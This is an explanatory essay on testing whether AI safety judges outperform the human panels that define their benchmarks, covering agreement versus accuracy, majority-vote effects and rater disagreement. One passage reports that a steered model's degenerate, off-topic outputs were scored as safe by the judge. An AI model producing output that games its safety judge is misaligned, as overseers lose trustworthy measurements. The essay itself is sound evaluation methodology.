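# Testing whether an AI judge outperforms the human overseers who define its benchmark

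## What the claim says, and why human labels alone cannot settle it

An AI judge is a model that rates or labels the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use AI judges to decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe, to compare versions of a model, to monitor systems already in use and to supply ratings for training. People once did most of this work, and researchers still test a judge by asking a group of people (the human panel) to rate some of the same outputs, then measuring how well the judge's ratings match theirs. The match is now often so close that papers describe judges as equal to human raters, or better. It is hard to test whether a judge is better, because the benchmark comes from the people it would have to outperform.

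Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) make a claim of this kind in *Chain of Risk*. They study whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, can produce harmful reasoning even when the final answer looks safe. The study covers 15 models, with 41,000 prompts per model and two texts per prompt. Two AI judges, Claude-4.5-Haiku and Gemini-Flash-3, scored the texts on 20 safety principles, using a scale from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe violation) for each principle. To check the judges, three people each scored 80 of the texts on the same principles, giving 1,600 scores per person.

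| Text | Measure | Judge with person | Person with person | Judge with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Correlation of scores | 0.799 | 0.742 | 0.780 |
| Reasoning | Cohen's kappa, safe/unsafe | 0.708 | 0.623 | 0.717 |
| Reasoning | Same score given | 84.7% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Final answer | Correlation of scores | 0.820 | 0.780 | 0.809 |
| Final answer | Cohen's kappa, safe/unsafe | 0.741 | 0.683 | 0.748 |
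| Final answer | Same score given | 86.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% |

The correlation is Pearson's, which reaches 1 when two raters' scores lie on a rising straight line. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, here on whether a score reaches 4, the threshold for "unsafe". Each figure is an average over pairs of raters, with six pairs of a judge and a person, three pairs of people, and one pair of judges. The table does not compare any scores with correct answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another, and that the scoring pipeline is a reliable proxy for human safety judgments. They do not conclude that the judges are more accurate than people.

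Even the narrower conclusion rests on only three people. If one of them was careless, that would lower the average for the human pairs more than the average for the judge–human pairs, because that person is in two of the three human pairs but only two of the six judge–human pairs. The averages alone cannot rule this out.

Papers now routinely compare a judge's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators labelled 90 items, with two annotators per item. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *Is it my preference?* (2026), a paper on attacks against the memory of AI agents, reports 88–90% agreement between its judges and adjudicated human labels, and 88.5–92% between two annotators. It describes the judges as about as reliable as an individual annotator. However, the first range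 measures agreement with a settled label, while the second measures agreement between individuals. This difference matters because *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling human ratings can create an apparent advantage for the judge.

### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is how often, or how closely, two raters' labels match, whether or not either is right. Accuracy is how often a rater's label matches the true label. The true label is the correct answer for an item, if there is one, whether or not anyone has observed it. Researchers seldom have the true label. They usually have a panel label, made for each item by averaging the panel's ratings or taking their majority or median. Software engineering studies commonly treat this pooled value as ground truth, as He and colleagues describe.

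One overall accuracy figure can mislead when unsafe outputs are rare. If 1% of a system's outputs are unsafe, a judge that passes everything is 99% accurate but catches none of the unsafe ones. Evaluators therefore report sensitivity, the share of truly unsafe items that the judge flags, separately from specificity, the share of truly safe items that it passes. The counts below come from a worked example in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The original example has 220 patients, some with a disease and some without; here they become 220 model outputs.

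| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 44 | 1 | 45 |
| Judge passes | 7 | 168 | 175 |
| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

The judge's sensitivity is 44 out of 51 (86.3%), its specificity is 168 out of 169 (99.4%), and its overall accuracy is 212 out of 220 (96.4%).

The meaning of the two percentages depends on the column headings. If "truly unsafe" is changed to "unsafe according to the panel", the same divisions measure agreement with the panel rather than correctness.

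### A perfect judge and a poor one can get the same score

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how far a judge's agreement with human labels can differ from its accuracy. In a set of 100 outputs, half are unsafe, and the human labels are right on 90. A judge that is always right matches the human labels on those 90 items, so it scores 90%. A judge that repeats all 10 human mistakes and makes 10 more on items the humans got right also scores 90%, but it is right on only 80 items.

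| Judge | Human mistakes it repeats | Further mistakes | Truly correct | Matches human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Repeats half the human mistakes | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90 |
| Repeats all the human mistakes | 10 | 10 | 80 | 90 |

The middle row is an addition to their example, but the arithmetic is the same. With only two possible labels, the judge and the human match whenever both are wrong, so each shared mistake offsets a new mistake by the judge elsewhere and leaves the score unchanged.

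Scoring a million items would measure the 90% more precisely, but the judge's accuracy could still be anything from 80% to 100%. A better estimate of the humans' error rate would not help either, because the example already assumes we know it exactly. To narrow the range, we would need to know how often the judge and the humans are wrong on the same items.

The benchmark can therefore hide real superiority. A program that copied the human labels would score 100% but be right on only 90 items, while the perfect judge would score 90% and rank below it. The benchmark can also rank a less accurate judge above a more accurate person. Suppose a person outside the panel errs on 12 of the 100 items, and the panel label is also wrong on just one of those 12. That person matches the panel label on 80 items, and the judge in the bottom row matches it on 90. The judge scores ten points higher, although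 it is right on 80 items and the person is right on 88.

Resnick and colleagues warn against assuming that a classifier's errors are unrelated to people's, since software may pick up on different features of an item or process them differently. Language-model judges' errors may also overlap with people's because developers steer the judges towards human labels. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, put four examples with the majority-vote label into the prompt, and nearly every judge's results improved. On one dataset of rated summaries, no judge passed their test without the examples and two passed with them. They credit the examples with bringing the models' scores closer to the distribution of human scores. If the majority vote was systematically wrong, a judge could pick up that error from the examples too.

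### Four claims that go by the same name

Someone who calls a judge "better than humans" may mean any of these:

1. The judge predicts the panel's label better than one person does.
2. The judge is more accurate than an average person.
3. The judge is more accurate than the panel.
4. The judge oversees AI systems better than the human process now in use.

Researchers can test how well a judge predicts the panel without having true labels. They need several people's ratings of each item, and they must score a person against the others in the same way as the judge. Calderon and colleagues propose leaving out one annotator, checking item by item whether the judge or that annotator comes closer to the remaining annotators' ratings, and repeating this for every annotator. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a significance test and an allowance for its lower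 cost. At least one model passed on nine of their ten datasets.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible judge under this procedure predicts the majority vote for categories and the mean for numerical ratings scored by squared distance. Such a judge would reproduce every mistake in the panel label. The procedure tests whether a model can stand in for an annotator, so this is not a flaw. They address separately whether models outperform people.

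Claims about accuracy need true labels, or outside evidence good enough to stand in for them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, come closer to this than most. At Google DeepMind they built an AI rater that searches the web to check whether a sentence written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, is factually correct, and ran it on 1,918 sentences. They also recruited 475 people from Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, without selecting for skill at fact-checking. An average person was right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote of the people who rated each sentence, between five and six on average, was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI rater 87.7%. (The AI rater's answer was itself a majority vote, over some 33 usable runs of the model per sentence.)

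So a judge might beat the average person by a few points and still lose to the majority vote of a few such people. In this study, the AI rater beat both. But an answer counted as right if it matched a "golden" label, which was the majority vote of three other people whom Google had trained in fact-checking. Jain and colleagues read through some of these labels and found them very accurate. That is a reason to trust the ranking, as are the large gap between 80.6% and 87.7% and the fact that the golden labels came from neither of the raters being compared. The study cannot show whether the AI rater is more accurate than the three trained people, because their majority vote defines the golden labels and would therefore always score 100%.

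Overseeing AI systems is a different job from labelling a fixed set of items, and an AI judge should be compared with whatever a company would otherwise use. Resnick and colleagues make this point about a platform deciding whether to let a language model moderate comments. Besides the model's score, the manager needs to know how well the alternative, often a human process, would have done. That process may include people with tools. Jain and colleagues found that on the 280 sentences where the AI rater had low confidence, it was right 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for the majority vote of unaided people. Passing only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the people also saw the search results and quoted evidence, but not the AI's verdict. A company that dropped its human raters because the AI scored 87.7% against their 75.1% would have ended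 up with a less accurate system than one that combined the two.

Using a judge for oversight also changes what it has to rate, because developers start to choose models by its scores. In *Chain of Risk*, Li and colleagues tried several ways of altering a model's internal activations to make its outputs safer, and measured the results with one of their judges on 20 prompts per variant. For one model, the best-scoring variant reduced the share of unsafe outputs by 65 percentage points, but when they read its outputs, they found text that was degenerate, repetitive or off topic. They suggest the judge may have scored this text as safe simply because it contained nothing harmful that anyone could act on. They rejected the variant and adopted one that had reduced the share by 40 points. High agreement with people on a fixed sample is weak evidence of how well a judge will perform when developers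 select models by its scores.

### What medicine does when the yardstick is imperfect

Medicine has worked on the same problem for longer. A new diagnostic test may well be better than the test available for evaluating it, so when the two disagree on a patient, it is unclear which is wrong. The FDA put this question to several of its advisory panels in 1998, and its nonbinding 2007 guidance sets out how companies should report the results.

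A reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. If one exists, the FDA recommends using it on at least some of the patients and reporting sensitivity and specificity. If none exists, experts may be able to construct one independently of the new test's results. Otherwise, the company should compare the new test with another method and report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity", although the calculations are the same.

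The FDA's example of 220 cases shows why the wording matters. It adds a second, imperfect test to the new one. In safety terms, the AI judge corresponds to the new test and the panel label to the imperfect one.

| Judge | Panel label | Items | Truly unsafe | Truly safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Unsafe | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Flags | Safe | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Passes | Unsafe | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Passes | Safe | 171 | 6 | 165 |

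Without the last two columns, an evaluator sees that the judge and panel agree on 211 of 220 items (95.9%), with positive percent agreement of 40 out of 44 (90.9%) and negative percent agreement of 171 out of 176 (97.2%). The last two columns show that the judge is right on 212 items and the panel on 205, and that on 7 items they agree but are both wrong. An evaluator who treated the panel's labels as the truth would overstate the judge's sensitivity (90.9% instead of 86.3%), understate its specificity (97.2% instead of 99.4%), and miss that the judge is more accurate than the panel.

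A new test that is better than an older one must disagree with it wherever it corrects an error, but those cases may be few. The FDA therefore goes too far when it warns that agreement "will be poor" if the new test is better, since agreement in its own example is 95.9%. The FDA is right that poor agreement can equally mean that the new test is bad, and that nobody can work out which from the two sets of results alone.

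Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. In an FDA example, quadrupling the number of healthy patients lowers positive percent agreement from 90.9% to 76.8%, although both tests behave as before. In *Chain of Risk*, Li and colleagues balanced their 80 texts across categories of failure, which they defined by the judges' own scores, but severe failures are rare in their full data. The agreement figures might therefore be quite different on everyday outputs.

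Three Google Health researchers, Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), applied the FDA's distinction to medical AI, where the benchmark is often a doctor's reading of an image. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, they accept as a reference standard either a widely agreed gold standard or a proxy that closely tracks the clinical outcome. When the benchmark is neither, the abstract of their comment recommends reporting agreement with a comparative method instead of claiming accuracy, sensitivity or specificity. By that rule, Li and colleagues could write that judge–human agreement "matches or exceeds" human–human agreement, but they would have needed other evidence to claim that the judge was more accurate than human raters.

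A safety team could try to get round the rule by declaring its panel the reference standard, since according to the FDA, opinion and practice in a field decide what counts as one. The team could then report accuracy, but the panel would be right by definition, so no judge could beat it. Medicine can often avoid this problem because, as Resnick and colleagues note, a biopsy, an operation or long follow-up eventually shows whether the tumour was there. If three people rate an output "unsafe", whether anything could check that rating in the same way depends on what they meant by the word.

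## Decide whether the labels stand for a fact, a written policy or people's opinions

A chatbot tells one user how much paracetamol to take in a day. It gives another user advice on a lawsuit, although its operator's written rules forbid legal advice. It tells a third user a joke about a religious group. A rater could mark all three replies "unsafe", but "unsafe" would mean something different each time, and so would the claim that an AI judge rates the reply better than people do. An evaluator can usually tell the cases apart by asking what would show that a label was wrong.

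| The label stands for | Example | What would show it to be wrong | What outperforming people means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | Whether a stated drug dose is dangerous | Dosing references, or what happens to patients | Being right more often |
| A written policy | Whether a reply breaks a rule | The full rule, or a ruling by whoever wrote it | Applying the rule correctly more often |
| People's opinions | Whether a remark offends a certain group | Asking more people in that group | Predicting the group's views better than a few of its members do |

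Safety datasets often mix the three kinds of label. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), each rater answered 16 or 24 questions per chatbot conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches. A single "yes" makes that rater's overall label "unsafe". A judge could do well on this overall label by spotting misinformation, even if it is poor at predicting what offends people. The dataset keeps the separate answers, so an evaluator can score the judge on each question.

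### Is there a right answer, and is every mistake equally bad?

Resnick and colleagues ask these two questions in a decision tree for choosing how to score a classifier. Whether a mistake on an easy case is worse than one on a hard case depends on whose losses the evaluator counts. A missed tumour does the patient the same harm whether it was easy or hard to see, but the hospital may suffer more legal and reputational damage from missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than from missing one that only 60% would have caught.

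| Is there an objective answer? | Is every mistake equally bad? | Are true labels available? | How to score the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Does not matter | There are none | Against each rater separately, then average the scores |
| Yes | No | Does not matter | The same, as a practical approximation |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Against the true labels |
| Yes | Yes | No | No theoretically justified method |

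Most evaluators would instead score the judge once against the raters' majority vote. Resnick and colleagues advise against this for matters of opinion, because a majority vote gives a 55–45 split and a 95–5 split the same label. Suppose 95% of people find 40 of a chatbot's replies offensive, and 55% find another 60 offensive. Judge A flags only the 60 borderline replies, and judge B flags only the 40 clear ones.

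| | Matches with a large panel's majority vote | Average matches with one person |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Judge B | 40 of 100 | 65 of 100 |

The majority vote ranks A first, although a randomly chosen person would agree with B almost twice as often. Averaging the scores against individual raters estimates how often that person would agree with each, and using more raters makes the estimate steadier. The estimate is unbiased only if the raters are representative of the people whose opinions matter and report what they really think, rather than clicking carelessly.

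The advice is less helpful when a question has an objective answer but some mistakes are worse than others. Scoring against individuals is a reasonable way to penalise a judge for missing what nearly everyone would have caught. But like any score based on human labels, it also penalises a judge for correcting a common error.

Resnick and colleagues prove that when a question has an objective answer, all mistakes are equally bad and no true labels are available, no panel size is guaranteed to give a judge the same score that true labels would. They also prove that a larger panel can rank two judges wrongly where a single rater would rank them correctly. They consider this combination of conditions uncommon, because objective facts usually come to light eventually and obvious errors usually do more harm than borderline ones. It may be more common in AI safety. For example, whether a set of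 laboratory instructions would let a novice make a dangerous pathogen has a definite answer, but nobody is going to follow the instructions to find out, and missing a danger that is hard to spot could be just as deadly as missing an obvious one. Where checking is possible, Resnick and colleagues recommend getting true labels for at least a sample of items.

### A written policy may allow more than one answer

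Labels based on a policy can fall on either side of the tree. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a rule against "dehumanizing" posts. Many platforms assume that the policy gives each post one correct label, so they take a split among raters to mean only that the post was hard to judge. A platform could instead treat the policy as general guidance, in which case a post that 90% of raters call dehumanizing counts as more dehumanizing than one that 60% do.

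Platforms write their policies with different aims. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small model for labelling content, describes the policies for frontline moderators as black-and-white rules that should leave as little as possible to personal judgement. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) describe the rules of Reddit, where they work, as deliberately flexible so that moderators can handle unforeseen situations.

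When rules are open to interpretation, a judge and a moderator can disagree without either of them breaking the policy. To find out how often this happens, O'Herlihy and Català had another model audit more than 193,000 decisions by a moderation model, checking whether Reddit's written rules could support each one. In a random sample, the auditor found 92.3% of the decisions defensible. Where the moderation model had allowed a post that human moderators removed, the auditor found the decision to allow it defensible 79.8% of the time.

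The auditor is itself an AI judge, and people checked it on only 30 cases, where its assessments correlated 0.66 with theirs. One of the paper's arguments for trusting it is also backwards. The argument is that an auditor biased towards the moderation model would have found few of the model's decisions defensible, but such an auditor would have found many.

Their experiment on the wording of rules is more convincing, because the same auditor assessed the same 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large question-and-answer community, under three versions of the community's rules. Given only the rules' titles, it judged that the opposite decision was also defensible in 18.2% of cases. This fell to 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with the full text, which included exceptions and examples. An evaluator should check that the judge and the human panel worked from the same text. If the panel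 had the full guidelines and the judge had a one-line summary, some of the judge's apparent mistakes may come from the summary.

Even the full text of a policy can leave some cases undecided. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three AI models assess whether replies complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (a version of kappa for more than two raters). One reply gave a detailed homeschool science curriculum but left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 found no falsehood in it, while another evaluator judged that it broke the rules on factual accuracy. Both readings are reasonable until someone with authority over the rule decides whether an omission can count as a falsehood.

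When labels stand for a written policy, a ruling of this kind is the closest thing to a true label, as long as whoever makes it has not seen the judge's answer. Some cases should perhaps be left without a ruling. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, lets raters mark a case as "underdetermined" by the policy.

### Raters who find two labels reasonable but can give only one

Most rating tasks have no such option. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater finds more than one label reasonable. They study what happens when the rater has to choose one.

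Suppose 100 people must label a comment "toxic" or "not toxic", and they split evenly. Half of them may find only "toxic" reasonable and the other half only "not toxic", or all 100 may find both labels reasonable and pick one at random. The split is the same in both cases, and Guerdan and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from such answers alone which labels the raters found reasonable. The difference matters to a platform that wants to remove anything people could reasonably call toxic, because half the raters would accept that label in the first case and all of them would in the second.

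A judge may also resolve these cases differently from people. If people tend to choose "not toxic" when both labels seem reasonable, and the judge tends to choose "toxic", they will disagree about comments they assess in the same way. Another judge that tends to choose "not toxic" in these cases could score higher, even if it makes more mistakes on clear ones.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this affects the choice of a judge, using nine commercial language models and 11 rating tasks that covered properties such as toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. For each way of measuring agreement with people, they picked the judge that scored best and checked how well it filtered out bad outputs or estimated how common they were. They report that judges chosen with single-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with labels that recorded every answer a rater found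 reasonable. On a toxicity task in the preprint, which compared eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small came seventh with single-choice labels, but Mistral Small came first when the labels allowed for both answers.

However, the human side of this comparison is partly simulated. The datasets contained only people's single choices, so the researchers had to assume how many people who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values based on how the AI models behaved when asked both ways. The best single-choice measure did nearly as well as theirs as long as fewer than about 20–30% of the people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. Nobody has measured that share for these tasks, so single-choice labels could be slightly or much worse in practice.

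Their recommendations are cheap enough to follow anyway:

- Tell raters what to do when two labels seem reasonable, for example by adding a "maybe" option defined for exactly that case.
- If that is impossible, ask people and the judge to tick every label they find reasonable, and compare how often each label gets a tick.
- If single-choice labels already exist, collect both kinds of answer for a small subset. In their simulations, 100 items were enough to do almost as well as having both for every item.
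- If no new ratings are possible, compare the full spread of people's answers with the spread of the judge's answers over repeated runs, instead of comparing majority labels.

### A different panel can give a different verdict

Even with a better rating form, researchers still have to decide whom to ask for ratings. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate the same summaries.

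| Comparison | Correlation, lowest to highest of the four qualities |
|---|---|
| Judge with the experts' average | 0.43–0.61 |
| Judge with the crowdworkers' average | 0.03–0.07 |
| Experts' average with the crowdworkers' average | 0.01–0.07 |
| One crowdworker with the other crowdworkers' average | 0.61–0.63 |

This judge would look reasonably good to an evaluator who had only the experts' ratings and useless to one who had only the crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers agreed well with each other, so they were not clicking at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so a weak judge is not the explanation either. Across six versions of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

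Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, but their ratings are more useful for comparing the 16 summarisation systems in SummEval. Differences between the systems explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on which article was summarised than on which system wrote the summary, so they are of little use for ranking the systems, however consistent they are.

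The cause of the split is unclear. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously, so the procedure may be partly responsible. SummEval is also about the quality of summaries, and a safety dataset might show a narrower split. Anyone auditing a judge should still check who was on the panel and whether another plausible panel would have given the same result.

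### Experts can hold incompatible standards

Choosing experts as raters may not produce a single standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together on the rating scales for 90 minutes, then rated eight aspects of each reply from 1 to 5.

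Agreement was poor on every aspect. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Raters disagreed more about replies on suicide or hallucinations than about replies on attention deficit disorder.

In interviews afterwards, the experts described different ideas of what a good reply should do. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold one would drive them away. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which are unavailable to a chatbot.

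The experts disagreed most clearly about whether replies were open enough about the limits of AI. Expert C gave high marks only if a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. A gave 170 replies a 4 on this aspect, and C gave 163 of those a 2. A judge that gave those 163 replies a 3 would match the average of A's and C's scores but disagree with both experts.

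Adding more experts would not solve this. *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that the researchers later polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who also split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their approach before rating and keeping the ratings from each approach separate. An evaluator could then test how well a judge applies A's standard or C's standard, rather than how close it comes to a compromise.

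They doubt that further discussion could settle such disputes, because one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. That seems too pessimistic about the dispute over AI's limits. A company could require every reply to say that it comes from an AI, and both psychiatrists could apply this rule even if they disagreed with it. The labels would then stand for the company's policy. Whether the policy helps patients would remain a factual question, and researchers would have to follow patients for months or years to answer it, rather than collect more ratings of single replies.

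### What it means to beat people on a matter of opinion

When a label stands for a group's opinion, an AI judge could outperform a human rater. Evaluators usually care about a group, such as all of a chatbot's users, and one member's answer may be a poor guide to what the group thinks. A judge can rarely outperform a person on that person's own opinion. It cannot know better than a user whether a joke offended that user, although people can misread things (an older rater might take the slang word "slay" as a threat).

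*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate behaviours are in different situations, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of the 555 combinations of behaviour and situation had about 40 ratings, on a scale from 0 to 9. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the average ratings than any of the 555 people did. It still made some large errors, such as rating reading in church at 2.7 when the average was 6.4.

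The comparison was uneven because the researchers asked the model to predict the average rating but asked people for their own. Someone who sincerely disagreed with the majority therefore counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are estimating a shared norm. That is plausible for behaviour on a bus, but less plausible for a question such as "Does this offend you?"

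Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) made the comparison fairer in *From Fallback to Frontline* by asking people to predict as well. At least 50 members of a group, such as women, said whether they personally found each of 120 online comments toxic. Other people and several AI models then estimated what percentage of the group would say so. For women, men and non-binary people, a single estimate from any of three GPT models had a lower average error than a single person's estimate. For women, a single GPT estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's direct answers.

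A model can easily beat one member of a group at estimating the group's opinion and still be badly wrong about it. Suppose 60% of the group find a comment toxic. One member's yes or no, treated as an estimate of 100% or 0%, has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging the answers of *k* members divides this error by *k*. A model that always answers 35% is wrong by 25 percentage points, so its squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625, about the same as the average of four members. Asking more members reduces the error further, but running the model again does not remove its bias.

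*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, found a similar contrast. A GPT-5 judge's ratings correlated with the group's average better than those of 29 of 36 participants, but averaging about two participants was enough to match it. (This number is the judge's rater equivalence.)

Amin and colleagues also found limits to the models' advantage. On chatbot conversations from the DICES data, a model's error grew as the group became more specific, and it was generally larger for less common groups. People were better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would see differently. Turning on a model's reasoning mode often made its predictions worse, mainly because the model shifted from estimating opinion, meaning how many people would call a comment toxic, to applying a definition of toxicity as if it were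 a written policy.

Accurately predicting a group's opinion does not give the group a say in the decision. Amin and colleagues accept that in high-stakes decisions the direct judgment of the people affected may matter more than statistical accuracy.

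## How an averaged panel makes a judge look better than people

Evaluators who want to know whether an AI judge is as good as people often compare the judge's agreement with the panel label to two people's agreement with each other. The judge's agreement tends to be higher even if the judge is no better than the people. Each person's ratings contain different slips, guesses and personal quirks. Averaging or voting cancels most of them out, so the panel label is easier to agree with than any single person's rating. A person scored against the panel label would benefit from this as much as the judge does.

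### Raters who are each right 80% of the time

Suppose several people rate 1,000 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. Each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Any two of them are both right on 640 replies (0.8 × 0.8 × 1,000) and both wrong on 40, so they agree on 680, or 68%.

Now three of them vote. The majority is right when all three are right (512 replies) or when exactly two are (384 replies), which makes 896 replies, or 89.6%.

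A judge is also right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. It matches the majority on about 717 of the 896 replies where the majority is right, and on about 21 of the other 104 because both are wrong, for a total of 738 replies, or 73.8%. An evaluator who compared this with the 68% would conclude that the judge is 5.8 points better than people, although they are equally accurate.

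A fourth person scored against the same three would also get 73.8%, so this is the matched human baseline for the judge's 73.8%. Even a worse judge can seem to beat people when compared with the 68%. For example, a judge that is right only 75% of the time matches the majority on 69.8% of replies.

The opposite mistake is to score people against a panel that includes them. If Ann is one of the three voters, the majority differs from her only when both of the others disagree with her. That happens on 160 replies. She is right on 32 of them and wrong on the other 128. She therefore matches the majority on 84% of replies, partly because her own vote counts towards it. The judge's 73.8% looks ten points worse than a person's score. To reach 84%, the judge would have to be right about 93% of the time.

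| People on the panel | Majority is right | Judge or outside person matches it | Panel member matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 68.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 73.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 76.5% | 81.4% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Very many | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Recruiting more raters makes leaving people in their own panel nearly harmless, but it worsens the comparison with the 68% by increasing the judge's undeserved lead from 5.8 points to 12.

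All these figures assume that people's mistakes are unrelated. When people tend to make the same mistakes, two of them agree more than 68% of the time and a vote corrects fewer errors, so the judge's false lead is usually smaller.

A model can score above the rate at which people agree with each other, though some evaluators treat that rate as a ceiling. In the example, a judge that is always right would match the three-person majority on 89.6% of replies, while two people would agree on 68%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Richie and colleagues in which models scored 67% and people scored 57% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

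### GPT-4 against 112 people

One of the largest panels in AI safety comes from the DICES data. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used 350 of its conversations, in which crowdworkers raised sensitive topics with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. Each of 112 other people rated the chatbot's final reply in all 350 conversations. The panel label for a reply was the share of these raters who called it unsafe.

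Movva and colleagues gave GPT-4, then a leading model, instructions similar to those given to people. For each conversation, GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence analysis and then rated the reply from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). The researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as "unsafe" to get yes-or-no answers like the people's.

| Rater | Correlation with the panel average |
|---|---|
| Median person | 0.51 |
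| Middle half of the people | 0.44–0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 |
| Average of three random people | 0.72 |

Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4 came closer to the panel average than 81% of the people did. Of the four other models they tested, only Llama 3.1 did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.58 at best. When they split the people at random into two halves, the averages of the halves correlated at 0.95.

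This comparison is fair because GPT-4 and each person are scored against the same panel average. Even if a person's own rating was part of that average, one rating among 112 would add only about 0.01 to that person's correlation. So GPT-4 predicted the panel better than most individuals. But three people together predicted it much better than GPT-4, for a reason that follows from a short derivation.

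### The averaging formula

We can treat each rating as the sum of a part that all the raters share and a part specific to the person who gave it. If each person's ratings are scaled to have a variance of 1, and any two raters correlate at *c*, then the shared part has a variance of *c*, because only the shared part makes their ratings rise and fall together. The individual part has the remaining variance, 1 − *c*.

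Averaging the ratings of *k* people leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the individual part by *k*. The shared part's fraction of the average's variance is then

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*) = *kc* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which *SCRIBE* (2026) uses to predict how reliable human ratings would be with more or fewer raters. It gives the correlation between the averages of two separate panels of *k* people. In the average of a very large panel, only the shared part is left. The average of *k* people correlates with that at the square root of the same fraction:

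√( *kc* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) ).

For one person, this is √*c*. The median person in DICES correlated at 0.51 with the panel average. The panel's 112 people are close enough to "very large" that *c* is about 0.51², or 0.26.

| People averaged | Predicted correlation with a very large panel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.88 |

The prediction for three people is the 0.72 that Movva and colleagues observed. The Spearman–Brown formula also predicts 0.95 for two halves of 56 people each, again as observed. Solving the averaging formula for GPT-4's 0.59 gives a *k* of about 1.5, so GPT-4 predicted the panel about as well as one and a half people. (This is its rater equivalence.)

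Beating 81% of the raters makes the judge's advantage seem larger than it is, because individuals' scores are close together. Half fall between 0.44 and 0.58, and averaging the median person's ratings with just one colleague's raises the score from 0.51 to about 0.64. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, GPT-5 also beat most individuals but only did about as well as two of them averaged together.

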